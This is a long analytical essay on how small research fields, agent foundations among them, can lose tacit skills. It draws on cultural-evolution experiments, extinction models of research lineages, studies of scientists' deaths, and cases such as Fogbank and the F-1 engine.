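The last column assumes that each student independently has a one-in-five chance of making a net, whatever the group's size. That estimate comes from an exchange about the experiment's results. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Dwight Read had also criticised Henrich's account of Tasmania earlier. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that members of larger groups were, if anything, slightly more likely to make nets, although the difference could easily be chance.

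The table supports a simpler conclusion than either side's, that larger groups kept the net mostly because they contained more people who might be making it. Nobody had to become more skilful. Derex counted this as support for the theory, since numbers are supposed to be the main mechanism, but it only weakly supports Henrich's particular equation. The effect of numbers alone is still worrying for a small research field. If each member has a one-in-five chance of keeping up a difficult method, there is about a 41 per cent chance that nobody in a group of four will keep it up.

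Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment as part of a large replication project and got the same main result. Kempe and Mesoudi's *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* reports a similar result with jigsaw puzzles. Scores rose over successive rounds of players when each player saw three earlier attempts, but not when each saw only one.

A paper-plane experiment gave the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), participants learned from one, two or four earlier participants, and the planes flew further over time only when they learned from one person. Derex and Mesoudi point out that participants had to watch every demonstrator for a minute and a half and could not choose the best. The larger groups did produce better planes to learn from, but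 the learners could not concentrate on them. Extra experts may therefore help a field very little if students can't tell which ones are good or can't get enough time with them.

But when progress depends on combining different ideas, members of tightly connected groups tend to innovate more slowly because they settle on the same solution. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that dense networks may still be best for skills that are hard to learn. A field of thirty people who all talk to one another can probably keep its methods alive but will have trouble finding different ones.

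### The kayaks of the Polar Inuit

In Henrich's model, skills decay over generations, but a small group can lose a skill much faster if the few people who have it die at about the same time. The usual example is the Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, of northwest Greenland. *The Cultural Niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older and more knowledgeable people. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows or certain fishing spears, and without kayaks they could not easily reach other Inuit who might have taught them. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the lost tools.

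The dates in this account don't fit the other evidence. LeMoine and Darwent (2016), in *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region*, state that kayaks and bows had gone out of use before Europeans first met the Inughuit in 1818. An epidemic in the 1820s therefore cannot have caused their loss. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, radiocarbon-dated pieces of antler from a kayak discovered in the region in 1921 and got a surprisingly recent date. They argue that local people had their own kayaking tradition and kept it up until shortly before the colonial period.

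So the Inughuit probably lost the kayak late, and perhaps quickly. Disease may still have been the cause, but only if there was an earlier outbreak. A change in sea ice or hunting could also have made kayaks less useful. The case is better evidence about recovery than about loss. The Inughuit got kayaks back because other Inuit, some of whom happened to move north, had never stopped making them.

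### Research lineages and the chance of dying out

In a small field, a technique's survival often depends on a few research lineages, the chains of teachers and students who pass it on. Even when experts train more than one successor on average, some train none, and a short run of bad luck can end a lineage. The branching process, a standard model from probability theory, shows how large this risk can be. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has estimated them for a real research field.

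Suppose that each expert trains a random number of successors who go on to practise the technique, and that this number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with an average of m. A lineage dies out if the lineages of all the first expert's successors die out, which includes the case where there are no successors. If q is the probability of eventually dying out, this gives

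q = exp(m(q − 1))

and the smallest solution is the answer. With m = 1.2, each generation of experts is on average a fifth larger than the last, which sounds healthy. Yet the probability that a single lineage dies out is 0.69. The first expert trains nobody at all with probability 0.30, and by the third generation of students about half of such lineages have ended. Most of the danger comes early, while few people have the skill, and a lineage that survives long enough to have dozens of members is fairly safe.

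Starting with more independent lineages greatly reduces the risk of loss. When each person trains an average of 1.2 successors, a single lineage dies out with probability 0.69. The probability that every lineage dies out is about 0.32 with three lineages and 0.02 with ten. Training more successors also helps. If the average rises to 1.5, the risk falls to 0.42 for one lineage and 0.07 for three. In AI alignment, the supply of experienced mentors limits how far this average can rise.

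If experts have an average of one successor or fewer, every lineage eventually dies out, however many there were at the start. In a field that has stopped growing, the number of posts is fixed, so each expert can place only one successor on average, and the lineages compete for the same jobs. The field may survive because somebody fills the posts, but over time the holders' training will tend to trace back to fewer and fewer teachers. Derex and Mesoudi describe the same process in models of cultural drift, where people copy one another at random and small populations lose their variety fastest. A field can lose a good method this way even if nobody judged it inferior.

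### Shared employers and funders

The figure of 0.02 for ten lineages holds only if nothing can end several of them at once. Research groups often share an employer, a funder or a building. Suppose that ten lineages depend on one funder, and that there is a one-in-ten chance that the funder withdraws and all ten end. The probability of losing everything is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.12

which is about five times as high as before. Adding more lineages can never bring it below 0.1 while they all depend on the same funder. A single group with separate money would do more for the field's survival than another ten groups supported by the original funder.

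The same reasoning applies to a shared employer. One decision by MIRI affected all ten of its agent foundations researchers, so they were not ten separate chances for the speciality to continue. People who lose their jobs together can still carry on elsewhere, so a closure need not end their lineages, but they all have to find new posts at the same time in a speciality that may have only a few.

### The truck factor

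Software developers use a rough measure of how much a project depends on individuals, called the truck factor or bus factor. It is the smallest number of people whose loss, through resignation or otherwise, would stall the project.

Avelino and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated the truck factor for 133 popular open-source projects on GitHub. They used each project's record of changes to work out who had mainly written each file, then removed the most important authors one at a time until more than half of the files had no author left. In 65 per cent of the projects, removing one or two people was enough. The team also asked developers about the results. In 84 per cent of the usable answers, developers agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors, but they agreed at least partly with the truck factor itself in only 53 per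 cent. The number is therefore a rough guide. A developer may understand a file without having written much of it, and someone who wrote a file years ago may have forgotten how it works.

The same group later studied what happens when these people actually leave. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), Avelino and colleagues followed 1,932 popular projects and found that 315 (16 per cent) had lost all their key developers. New developers took over 128 of these (41 per cent). The reason they gave most often was that they used the software themselves.

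Losing the key people was thus often, but not always, fatal to a project. Research groups may do worse than these software projects, because an obscure experimental technique lacks two advantages of popular software. Source code is an unusually complete record, since a newcomer can run it, change it and see at once whether it still works, and popular software has many users with a reason to rescue it.

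A research team can estimate its truck factor by listing its methods instead of its files and noting who has carried out each one without help. People who have only read about a method or watched it shouldn't count, for the same reason that having "all the particulars" of the laser wasn't enough.

### Scoring posts by urgency

The nuclear industry, which faced the retirement of many of its most experienced engineers, uses a score that takes into account when a loss is likely, which the truck factor does not. *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2006) describes a method developed at the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public utility. Managers score each employee from 1 to 5 on how soon they will leave, where 5 means this year or next and 1 means at least five years away. They also score, from 1 to 5, how critical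 the post is. A 5 means the knowledge is essential, unwritten and unique to this person, and a replacement would need years of training. A 1 means the employer could easily hire someone with the same skills.

The product of the two scores runs from 1 to 25. A result of 20 or more calls for immediate action, and 16 to 19 calls for a plan to staff the post. An invented research team of five might look like this:

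| Team member | Time to departure | How critical | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, leaving within a year, the only person who can run the experiments | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Experimenter, leaving in the third year, with some notes and a partly trained colleague | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Founder, leaving within a year, whose decisions two colleagues have long shared | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Theorist, no plans to leave, the only master of a proof technique | 1 | 5 | 5 |
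| Assistant, leaving within a year, whose work many applicants could do | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The engineer's knowledge is the most urgent to pass on, well ahead of the founder's, though outsiders would probably worry most about losing the founder. The team should have someone else start running the experiments under the engineer's supervision straight away.

The theorist and the assistant have the same score, which is misleading because the team can advertise the assistant's post, whereas a whole line of work stops if the theorist falls ill. A distant departure lowers the score, which suits an employer who knows when most of its staff will retire. But researchers often leave at a few months' notice, so a team of five can't rely on the expected dates. The truck factor helps here because it doesn't depend on those dates. It is one for any project that needs the proof technique, whatever the theorist's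 plans. A small team would do well to treat every criticality rating of 5 as urgent. A second person should start learning the proof technique now, while the theorist still has time to correct their attempts.

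## What happens to research when a leading scientist dies or leaves

Managers who score positions by urgency have to guess how much each departure would hurt. Economists have tried to measure that harm by comparing people's output before and after they lose a colleague.

Ordinary departures are poor evidence of how losing a scientist affects research, because people choose when to leave. If a scientist leaves because a line of work has stopped producing results, the remaining colleagues would have published less anyway. If a scientist leaves a thriving group for a better offer, the group's growth may hide the loss. The timing of a sudden death is much less likely to depend on how the research is going. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026), which compares scientists' career totals, acknowledges that studies of sudden deaths are much better at establishing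 cause and effect.

Researchers still have to estimate what would have happened without the death, and for this they use a control group. Suppose that scientists who lose a co-author go from 4 papers a year to 3.6, while similar scientists whose co-author is still alive go from 4 to 3.9. The bereaved scientists kept 90 per cent of their output and the others kept 97.5 per cent, so the estimated effect of the death is

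0.90 / 0.975 − 1 = −7.7 per cent

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups' output would have changed in parallel without the death, so careful researchers check that it did so beforehand.

### Co-authors of stars who died suddenly

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5 per cent of the profession, who had large grants, many citations or patents, or prestigious honours. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. On average, they died at 57, having published about 140 papers and received $11 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

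The study followed 5,267 co-authors of stars who died, all at American medical schools. The team matched nearly every one with a co-author of a living star who had a similar career stage, publication record and history of joint papers with the star. It then counted each person's papers per year, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. After the star's death, this output fell by about 8 per cent relative to that of the matched co-authors, or by about 5 per cent excluding papers written with the star. The fall became statistically clear after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing, which makes grief an unlikely explanation.

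The effect is surprisingly large given that most co-authors had only loose ties to the star. The average co-author had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last of them published nine years before the star's death.

The star's closest and most recent co-authors had slightly larger losses than the others, but the differences were small and could easily be chance. They should have been larger if the co-authors had lost only the star's labor. Co-authors at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere, although this is hard to interpret because a university may have compensated the people it employed. Access to grant money doesn't explain the fall either, since co-authors suffered no more when the star, or one of the star's collaborators, had sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications.

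Shared ideas seem to have mattered more. The team compared the subject keywords on papers that the star and the co-author had written separately. The estimated fall was about 17 per cent for the quarter of co-authors with the most overlap and about 6 per cent for the rest, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Co-authors of the most cited stars also appeared to lose more than others, but co-authors of the best-funded stars did not.

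Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the stars had been an "irreplaceable source of ideas" for people working on similar problems. That sounds more like research taste than practical skill. The head of a large laboratory probably does few of the experiments, so other people would usually still have the practical skill. Co-authors who had trained under the star did no worse than other co-authors, perhaps because they had already learned what they needed. However, there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

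Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, measured intellectual closeness more finely. They studied 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and 9,006 of their co-authors. Two scientists counted as close if they published in journals that cite much the same literature. Si and Wang then compared the closest 40 per cent of co-authors and the most distant 15 per cent with those in between, whose output barely changed.

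| Output after the death, relative to co-authors at middle distance | Close co-authors | Distant co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 11% lower | 14% lower |
| Papers in the more-cited half of their field | 13% lower | 10% lower |
| Papers weighted by the journal's citation rate | 18% lower | No clear difference |
| Papers in the top 15% of their field for citations | 11% lower | No clear difference |

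Si and Wang think close co-authors lose a source of ideas, which affects their best work. They think distant co-authors lose a specialist whose skills they don't have, so they finish fewer papers of any kind. Losing a specialist is more like a laboratory losing the only person who could run its instrument.

The evidence about distant co-authors is weaker. Si and Wang compared them with other bereaved co-authors, not with researchers who had lost no co-author. A formal test could not rule out that the loss of papers simply shrinks with distance (p = 0.16). The sample is also unusual. Si and Wang found the deaths by looking for people who published more than 20 papers in one year and almost none two years later, and hardly anyone in a small field publishes that much.

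### Outsiders move in

*Superstar Extinction* ended by suggesting that when one circle of collaborators shrinks, another might slowly grow to replace it. Data on co-authors alone could not test this, so Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at everyone who published on the dead star's topics. The title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

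"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. About half died after a long illness, but the main results held for the sudden deaths alone.

The difficult step was deciding what counted as a star's field. The team took each paper from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory. For each paper, they used PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, to list articles on similar topics. PubMed finds these using the words in titles and abstracts and the subject headings that professional indexers assign. Each list became one subfield. The method ignores citations and co-authorship, so a subfield can include people who never met the star.

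Ira Herskowitz, a San Francisco biologist who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in his final years, so he had 12 subfields. One was built around a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, for which PubMed listed 72 related articles. The 452 stars who died had 3,076 subfields in total, which the team compared with 31,142 subfields built the same way around papers by living stars. The counts excluded the stars' own papers.

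After a death, papers by the star's collaborators, meaning anyone who had ever published with the star, fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the control subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Both changes grew over time. Collaborators had been writing only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the net effect was roughly

0.11 × (−20.7) + 0.89 × 8.6 = +5.4 per cent

This is close to the team's direct estimate of 5.2 per cent, which is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The team could also identify authors only if they worked at American medical schools or had NIH grants, so some authors counted as outsiders may have been former collaborators in industry or abroad.

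The rise in papers by outsiders was steepest among those that later attracted the most citations, while the number of little-cited papers fell slightly. The outsiders worked on central topics in the subfield but drew on different and more recent literature. Growth came only from papers that cited nothing else in the subfield, and mostly from papers that did not cite the star. Most of the outsiders had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though they were not necessarily new to science, and the star's existing rivals accounted for little of the growth.

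### Where outsiders stayed away

Direct obstruction by the stars explains very little of this pattern. Only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH grant panels in the five years before they died, and only three edited journals. Outsiders moved in mainly where the star had been especially eminent. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to compete with such a person.

Even after a very eminent star died, outsiders were slower to enter some subfields than others. Entry was weaker where the existing papers were very similar in topic or mostly cited one another, and where the researchers formed a clique, measured by how often two people who shared a co-author had also published together. The star's collaborators seemed to matter too. Fewer outsiders came when they sat on NIH panels, wrote many journal editorials (a sign that they were editors), or held a large share of the subfield's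 funding.

These differences all pointed in the same direction, but several were not statistically significant, and the team treats them as correlations. If they are real, a small field that loses its leader may have trouble attracting outsiders. In a field of thirty people, most of whom have worked together, an outsider would find the kind of clique that seems to discourage entry.

Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and subfields grew most where the star's work had been losing momentum. Some of the growth may therefore have occurred because problems were ready for a new approach and outsiders could try one once the star was gone.

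### Inventors and their teams

Most people who leave a research team are not stars. *Team-specific capital and innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records to study a more ordinary group, the co-inventors of 4,714 people who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors' earnings were 4 per cent lower than those of similar inventors, and their citation-weighted patent counts were 15 per cent lower.

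Disruption at the firm did not explain the fall. The team checked by looking at inventors who worked at the same firm as the deceased but had never shared a patent with them.

The more an inventor had worked with a collaborator who died, the more the inventor lost, whereas there was no such clear pattern among the co-authors of scientific stars. Most of the lost patents were ones the pair would have produced together. Jaravel and colleagues attribute this to team-specific capital, which is skill and knowledge that is useful only with a particular partner. It grew as a pair completed more projects, so it did not depend only on how well the two suited each other from the start. A successor cannot inherit this kind of tacit knowledge, and even an equally skilled one would have to build it up again with the survivor.

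In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2026) studied 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany to see whether it matters where the lost collaborator worked. According to *The Innovation Shock*, Bocconi University's summary of the research, inventors who lost a collaborator outside their own firm produced about 8 per cent fewer patents, or 14 per cent fewer when weighted by citations. Losing a collaborator inside the firm made practically no difference, unless that person had been a high performer.

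Poege and colleagues credit the firms' ability to hire and their systems for recording and sharing knowledge. Where both were strong, the surviving colleagues sometimes became more productive than before. *Filling the Gap* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, explained the same pattern differently. It argued that an employer with a gap to fill depends more on the remaining colleagues, who can then demand better resources and conditions. Colleagues at the same site were indeed more likely to be promoted in the first year after the death, and less likely to leave in the first six months. The promotions were concentrated where the dead inventor had held a senior post.

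The contrast between inside and outside is therefore better established than the reason for it. If the newer explanation is right, organisations can protect themselves against the loss of most individual colleagues. But a German engineering firm can hire from a large labour market, while a small research field may have no qualified applicants.

The 2022 version reports that about 60 per cent of the collaborators at other sites had once worked at the same site as the survivor, before one of the two moved. The study did not estimate the effect for these pairs separately, but the loss among outside collaborators suggests that people who move away often go on helping their old colleagues. A field may get some of the same benefit if its former members still answer questions.

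Teams can also keep some of what they know by moving together. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that American inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But inventors who had worked together before were likely to move to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive. This gives funders a reason to rehire several members of a disbanded team at one place, even if each could find a separate job.

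### People and buildings in German universities

When the Nazi government dismissed mostly Jewish scientists from German universities in the 1930s, some departments lost a large part of their staff while others lost nobody. A decade later, Allied bombing destroyed some departments' buildings and spared others. Neither kind of loss depended much on how well a department's research was going, so Waldinger could compare the effects of losing people with the effects of losing facilities in *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016).

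Losing 10 per cent of its scientific staff to the dismissals reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much output normally varied. Losing 10 per cent of its facilities to bombing reduced it by only 0.05. The departments recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals, which Waldinger said "effectively killed departments, even in the very long run", as quoted by the research-data company Clarivate. Waldinger also studied the doctoral students of professors who had gone, but that work is more about training than output.

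Some of the difference is probably because money can rebuild a laboratory fairly quickly, while a department that has lost its best people may struggle to attract others as good. The result might be different today in subjects where a single instrument costs hundreds of millions.

Many of the dismissed scientists were part of the emigration Burke described, so these results show how hard it is for a department to recover from losing people but don't measure how much knowledge science as a whole lost.

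The war in Ukraine has damaged both scientists' work and their buildings, which makes the two effects harder to separate. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger found that Ukrainian scientists were publishing about 10 per cent fewer papers. About 5 per cent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, and 22 per cent of the top universities had suffered physical destruction.

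### What the counts can miss

All of these studies measure output, mainly papers, patents and citations. They do not record whether anyone can still carry out the scientist's methods, and a field can publish more while losing a technique.

Suppose the head of a laboratory is the only person who can make a certain delicate measurement. After the head dies, outsiders arrive with a newer method, work on similar questions and attract more citations. By the measures in the 2019 study, the subfield would look healthier than before, although nobody could make the original measurement any more. Publication counts cannot show whether the field abandoned the technique or lost it. The outsiders in the study cited little of the subfield's earlier work, which is consistent with their having brought their own methods, but also with the old methods still being in use elsewhere.

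Averages can also hide a serious loss. The 112 stars in *Superstar Extinction* had about 47 co-authors each. If one of the 47 depended entirely on the star for some technique and stopped publishing, the group's output would fall by only about 2 per cent. The average would look the same as if every co-author had published slightly less, even though a capability had disappeared.

The academic samples also leave out many of the people who matter most for tacit knowledge. *Superstar Extinction* covers faculty members, so it includes former students only if they later got a faculty post. An indispensable technician would not be among the stars whose deaths it examines. The inventor studies come closer to covering such people because they include people of ordinary reputation.

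Unlike the departures that most fields face, sudden death leaves no time for a handover and no way to consult the person afterwards. The estimates therefore probably overstate what a field loses when someone retires or changes jobs. But advance notice may help less than one would hope. In the 2019 study, the results were broadly similar for stars who died after a long illness, some of whom could have prepared successors, although the team did not know which of them had tried.

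Whether these results apply elsewhere depends mostly on the size of the surrounding field. The subfields in the 2019 study were very narrow and in one sense small, sometimes with only a few dozen related papers. But they belonged to a profession with more than 200,000 faculty members at American medical schools alone, many of whom had training and grants they could turn to a neighbouring topic. The outsiders who moved in published more in the dead star's subfield and less elsewhere, with no increase in their total output.

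A speciality with twenty researchers and one or two funders has far fewer such neighbours. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields that work differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Agent foundations is much closer to pure mathematics than to cell biology.

### Departure as a loss and as an opening

Some evidence supports seeing a departure mainly as a loss. The output of co-authors, inventors and departments fell for years after they lost a colleague, and often did not recover. On this view, a field should try hard to keep its leading people and to get others working closely with them before they die or leave.

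The other view is that a leading scientist's departure makes room for newcomers. Outsiders had avoided working in the most eminent scientists' areas, and when they did enter, their work was unusually influential. A field that accepts this view would worry less about replacing its founder. It might also fund newcomers who disagree with the founder while the founder is still there, to get some of the benefit early.

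The 2015 version of the paper on 452 stars, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, leaned towards the second view and concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". The 2019 version is more cautious and calls the implications for society ambiguous, partly because gatekeeping may help a field at its start. A founder who holds newcomers to shared assumptions and methods may allow them to build on one another's work. The chance of shaping a field may also encourage people to risk starting one.

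Both views can be right about the same death, because they concern different people. The collaborators lost something and the outsiders gained something. The balance for the field depends on how many of its researchers belong to each group, and here a small field is at a disadvantage. If the star's collaborators write a share c of the papers, the percentages from the 2019 study give a net change of

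−20.7c + 8.6(1 − c) per cent

When a field loses its leader, its total output stays the same if the leader's collaborators wrote about 29 per cent of its papers. In the life sciences they wrote only 11 per cent, so the rise in outsiders' output more than made up for the fall in collaborators' output. If collaborators write half of a field's papers, the same percentage changes in each group's output imply that the field's output falls by about 6 per cent. If they write 80 per cent, it falls by about 15 per cent.

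The percentages would not carry over exactly. If the evidence on cliques is sound, the rise among outsiders would probably be smaller in a tight-knit field and would offset less of the loss. A funder could counter this by paying people from neighbouring fields to enter. They could restore the number of papers fairly quickly, but they would not bring back a technique that only the departed leader had mastered.

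## Techniques that were lost and what it took to recover them

Money can sometimes bring back a lost technique, as the American government found when it needed more Fogbank, a code-named material in some of its nuclear warheads. Fogbank's composition and purpose are secret, but much of its production history is public because Congress's auditors investigated after restarting production went badly.

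### Fogbank

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank, a material for the W76 nuclear warhead, in the 1980s and stopped in 1989. The government later dismantled the production line, leaving only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that the plant had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

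NNSA knew from the start that Fogbank was a risk and listed it among the programme's highest. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Until then it would practise in the pilot plant, and it would also develop an easier substitute as a fallback. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. NNSA stopped funding the pilot work in 2003 to support other warheads, then resumed part of it in 2004. It dropped the substitute almost immediately, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record of nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

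In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Solving the production problems took $22 million of this, and reviving the substitute took $23 million. The other $24 million kept a second plant on standby, which included keeping up the skills of the technicians who were waiting to assemble the warheads. (The figure of $92 million that circulates online seems to count the substitute twice.)

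A Los Alamos National Laboratory journal published the explanation in 2009, and The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes it. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new plant produced a purer material than the old one, and the warhead needed one of the impurities. The old process had always left enough of it in the material, so the original makers had relied on it without knowing. Once the engineers understood this, they changed the process to restore the impurity, and NNSA recertified it in 2008.

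### Whether better records would have helped

Better records would not have solved the problem, because the original makers could only have written down what they knew. A fuller manual would have described how to purify the ingredients, but a modern engineer with better equipment would have seen no harm in purifying them further. Retired staff might have recognised a bad batch sooner, but they couldn't have named the cause either. Collins calls this unrecognized knowledge, because neither the teacher nor the pupil knew that the extra purification mattered.

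The makers might have helped their successors by analysing every batch for substances with no known function and storing samples to compare with new material. Few manufacturers would pay for that without a reason to suspect trouble. Continuous production would probably have protected the knowledge better. A working plant that switched to a cleaner process would have seen the new batches fail while it could still make good ones the old way, so it would have known to compare the two processes. The two breast-cancer laboratories discovered their difference in stirring through this kind of comparison.

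NNSA disputed GAO's claim that it had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. In a response reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA said it "did not lose the recipe" but had to rebuild a production line from nothing, which retirements made harder. The agency had its reputation to protect, but its answer is partly right. Enough of the recipe survived for engineers to reconstruct it. However, the material they made by following it didn't work, and for some years the United States couldn't make Fogbank even with the recipe.

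GAO mostly blamed management, and noted that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further and concludes that restarting production only needed some priority. The group favours disarmament and was answering people who had used the Fogbank trouble to argue for designing new warheads. Both explanations of the delay seem fair. The pilot plant did teach NNSA that certain techniques strongly affected quality, and with more time there the engineers might have met the impurity problem before it held anything up. But they would still have had to discover it, however well the work was scheduled.

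### The F-1 rocket engine

NASA still has the design documents for the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, despite a popular story that it threw them away. They include the documents for the F-1, the huge kerosene engine that powered the rocket's first stage. Saturn V rockets launched 65 of these engines between 1967 and 1973, according to *Blast from the Past* (2013). Around 2012, NASA was considering large kerosene engines for a new rocket, but nobody at its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama had real experience with anything of that size. A team of young engineers there had the drawings but decided they also needed to take an engine apart.

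The drawings left out a good deal because the builders had worked by hand and to tight deadlines, and every engine had its own undocumented quirks. The team found thousands of welds, some of which would have taken a day each. Workers had also drilled by hand the holes in the injector, the plate that sprays fuel into the engine. One worker had started a hole in the wrong spot, noticed, moved the drill and carried on, and NASA would have flown the engine like that. The engineers were pleased to find such flaws, because a flawed part that passed inspection shows how far a builder could safely depart from the drawing. The builders of the TEA laser had lacked the same information about their electrodes.

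The original builders hadn't known some things themselves. Early F-1 engines tended to explode on the test stand because the burning gases began to swirl. The builders fixed this by trial and error, using metal barriers on the injector, but never established whether they had found the best arrangement.

The tools for taking the F-1 engine apart had also disappeared. The team scanned the outside, used the scans to design new tools, and printed one of them in metal in less than half a day. They then scanned each part as it came off, which gave them a full computer model. They took the gas generator, a small rocket motor that drives the fuel pumps, from a second engine. The generator's seals had hardened or rotted, and making new ones took some chemistry because plastics had changed so much since the 1960s. NASA fired the generator for 20 seconds on 10 January 2013 and fired it several more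 times that winter. Engineers who had worked on the original F-1 helped with the tests.

Refurbishing old F-1 parts is much easier than making new ones, and NASA's new rocket uses solid-fuel boosters, so nobody has found out how long it would take to build a complete F-1 again. The Marshall engineers admired the old welding but did not want to copy it, since they would now cast many of those parts in one piece. So this is partly a case of abandonment rather than loss. NASA could probably build a better engine of the same size today, but to copy the F-1 exactly, it would have to train a workforce of welders in a craft nobody else needs.

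### Can a technology be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". This challenged the common belief that disarmament is pointless because nobody can uninvent the bomb. The physics would stay in the textbooks, but designing a weapon also takes judgment that people acquire by working under experienced designers. If design stopped and the last designers died without training anyone, a later generation would have to reinvent the weapons and could not simply copy them. Complete disarmament might not be necessary, because a ban on testing would also stop designers from gaining the experience.

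*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary, gives some of the evidence that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it still took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the United States, although several British scientists had worked on the American project. The weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that their enormous computer programs had not replaced human judgment. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

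One objection is that reinvention is easier than invention, because the second group already knows the technique can work. It can keep going after failures, as the Glasgow physicists did with their sapphire, and can skip known dead ends. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes an exchange in which the writer Jonathan Schell argued that nobody can erase nuclear knowledge. The policy analyst Christopher Ford accepted that this might be true, but thought a country could find it "terribly hard to re-learn" what it had once been able to do.

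The Soviet and British delays are inconclusive evidence. Much of the Soviet effort went into producing the necessary materials in a country devastated by war, so acquiring tacit knowledge can't account for all four years. MacKenzie and Spinardi also conceded that people willing to take short cuts might make a crude weapon reasonably quickly, so their argument is stronger for advanced designs than for simple ones. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last, along with dismantling the institutions and materials that support the weapons.

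Fogbank suggests that knowing something is possible can also do harm. NNSA gave up its substitute material largely because it had made Fogbank before, although it had warned in a review of an earlier warhead programme that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. Knowing that a technique once worked is a good reason to persist with it, but hardly helps in estimating how long the work will take.

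### How fast organisations forget

In both the Fogbank and F-1 cases, production stopped and the workforce left, so it is hard to tell which did more damage. An organization can lose a skill because the workers who stay don't practice it, or because workers leave while they still have it. Factory records help somewhat in separating these effects, because production often slows without stopping and many factories make the same product.

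Economists usually begin with the learning curve, the tendency of labour per unit to fall as a factory gains experience. The simplest version assumes that experience is permanent, so that the thousandth ship counts for as much as the first. To allow for forgetting, researchers let the stock of experience shrink a little every month:

K(this month) = λ × K(last month) + output last month

Here K is the stock of experience and λ is the fraction that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, no experience is lost. Researchers choose the value of λ that best predicts how much labour the factory used.

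In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards mass-produced in the Second World War. They estimated that the yards lost about a quarter of their experience every month. Thompson (2007) studied the same ships with better data in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and estimated a loss of only about 4 to 6 per cent a month. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's TriStar airliner. After output fell sharply in the 1970s, Lockheed needed more labour per aircraft than before, which the simple learning curve cannot explain. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost 39 per cent of its experience a year, or about 4 per cent a month.

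| Study | Product | Loss per month | Experience left after a year without production | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Liberty ships | 25% | 3% | 2.4 months |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | 4–6% | 48–61% | 11–17 months |
| Benkard | TriStar airliner | 4% | 61% | 17 months |
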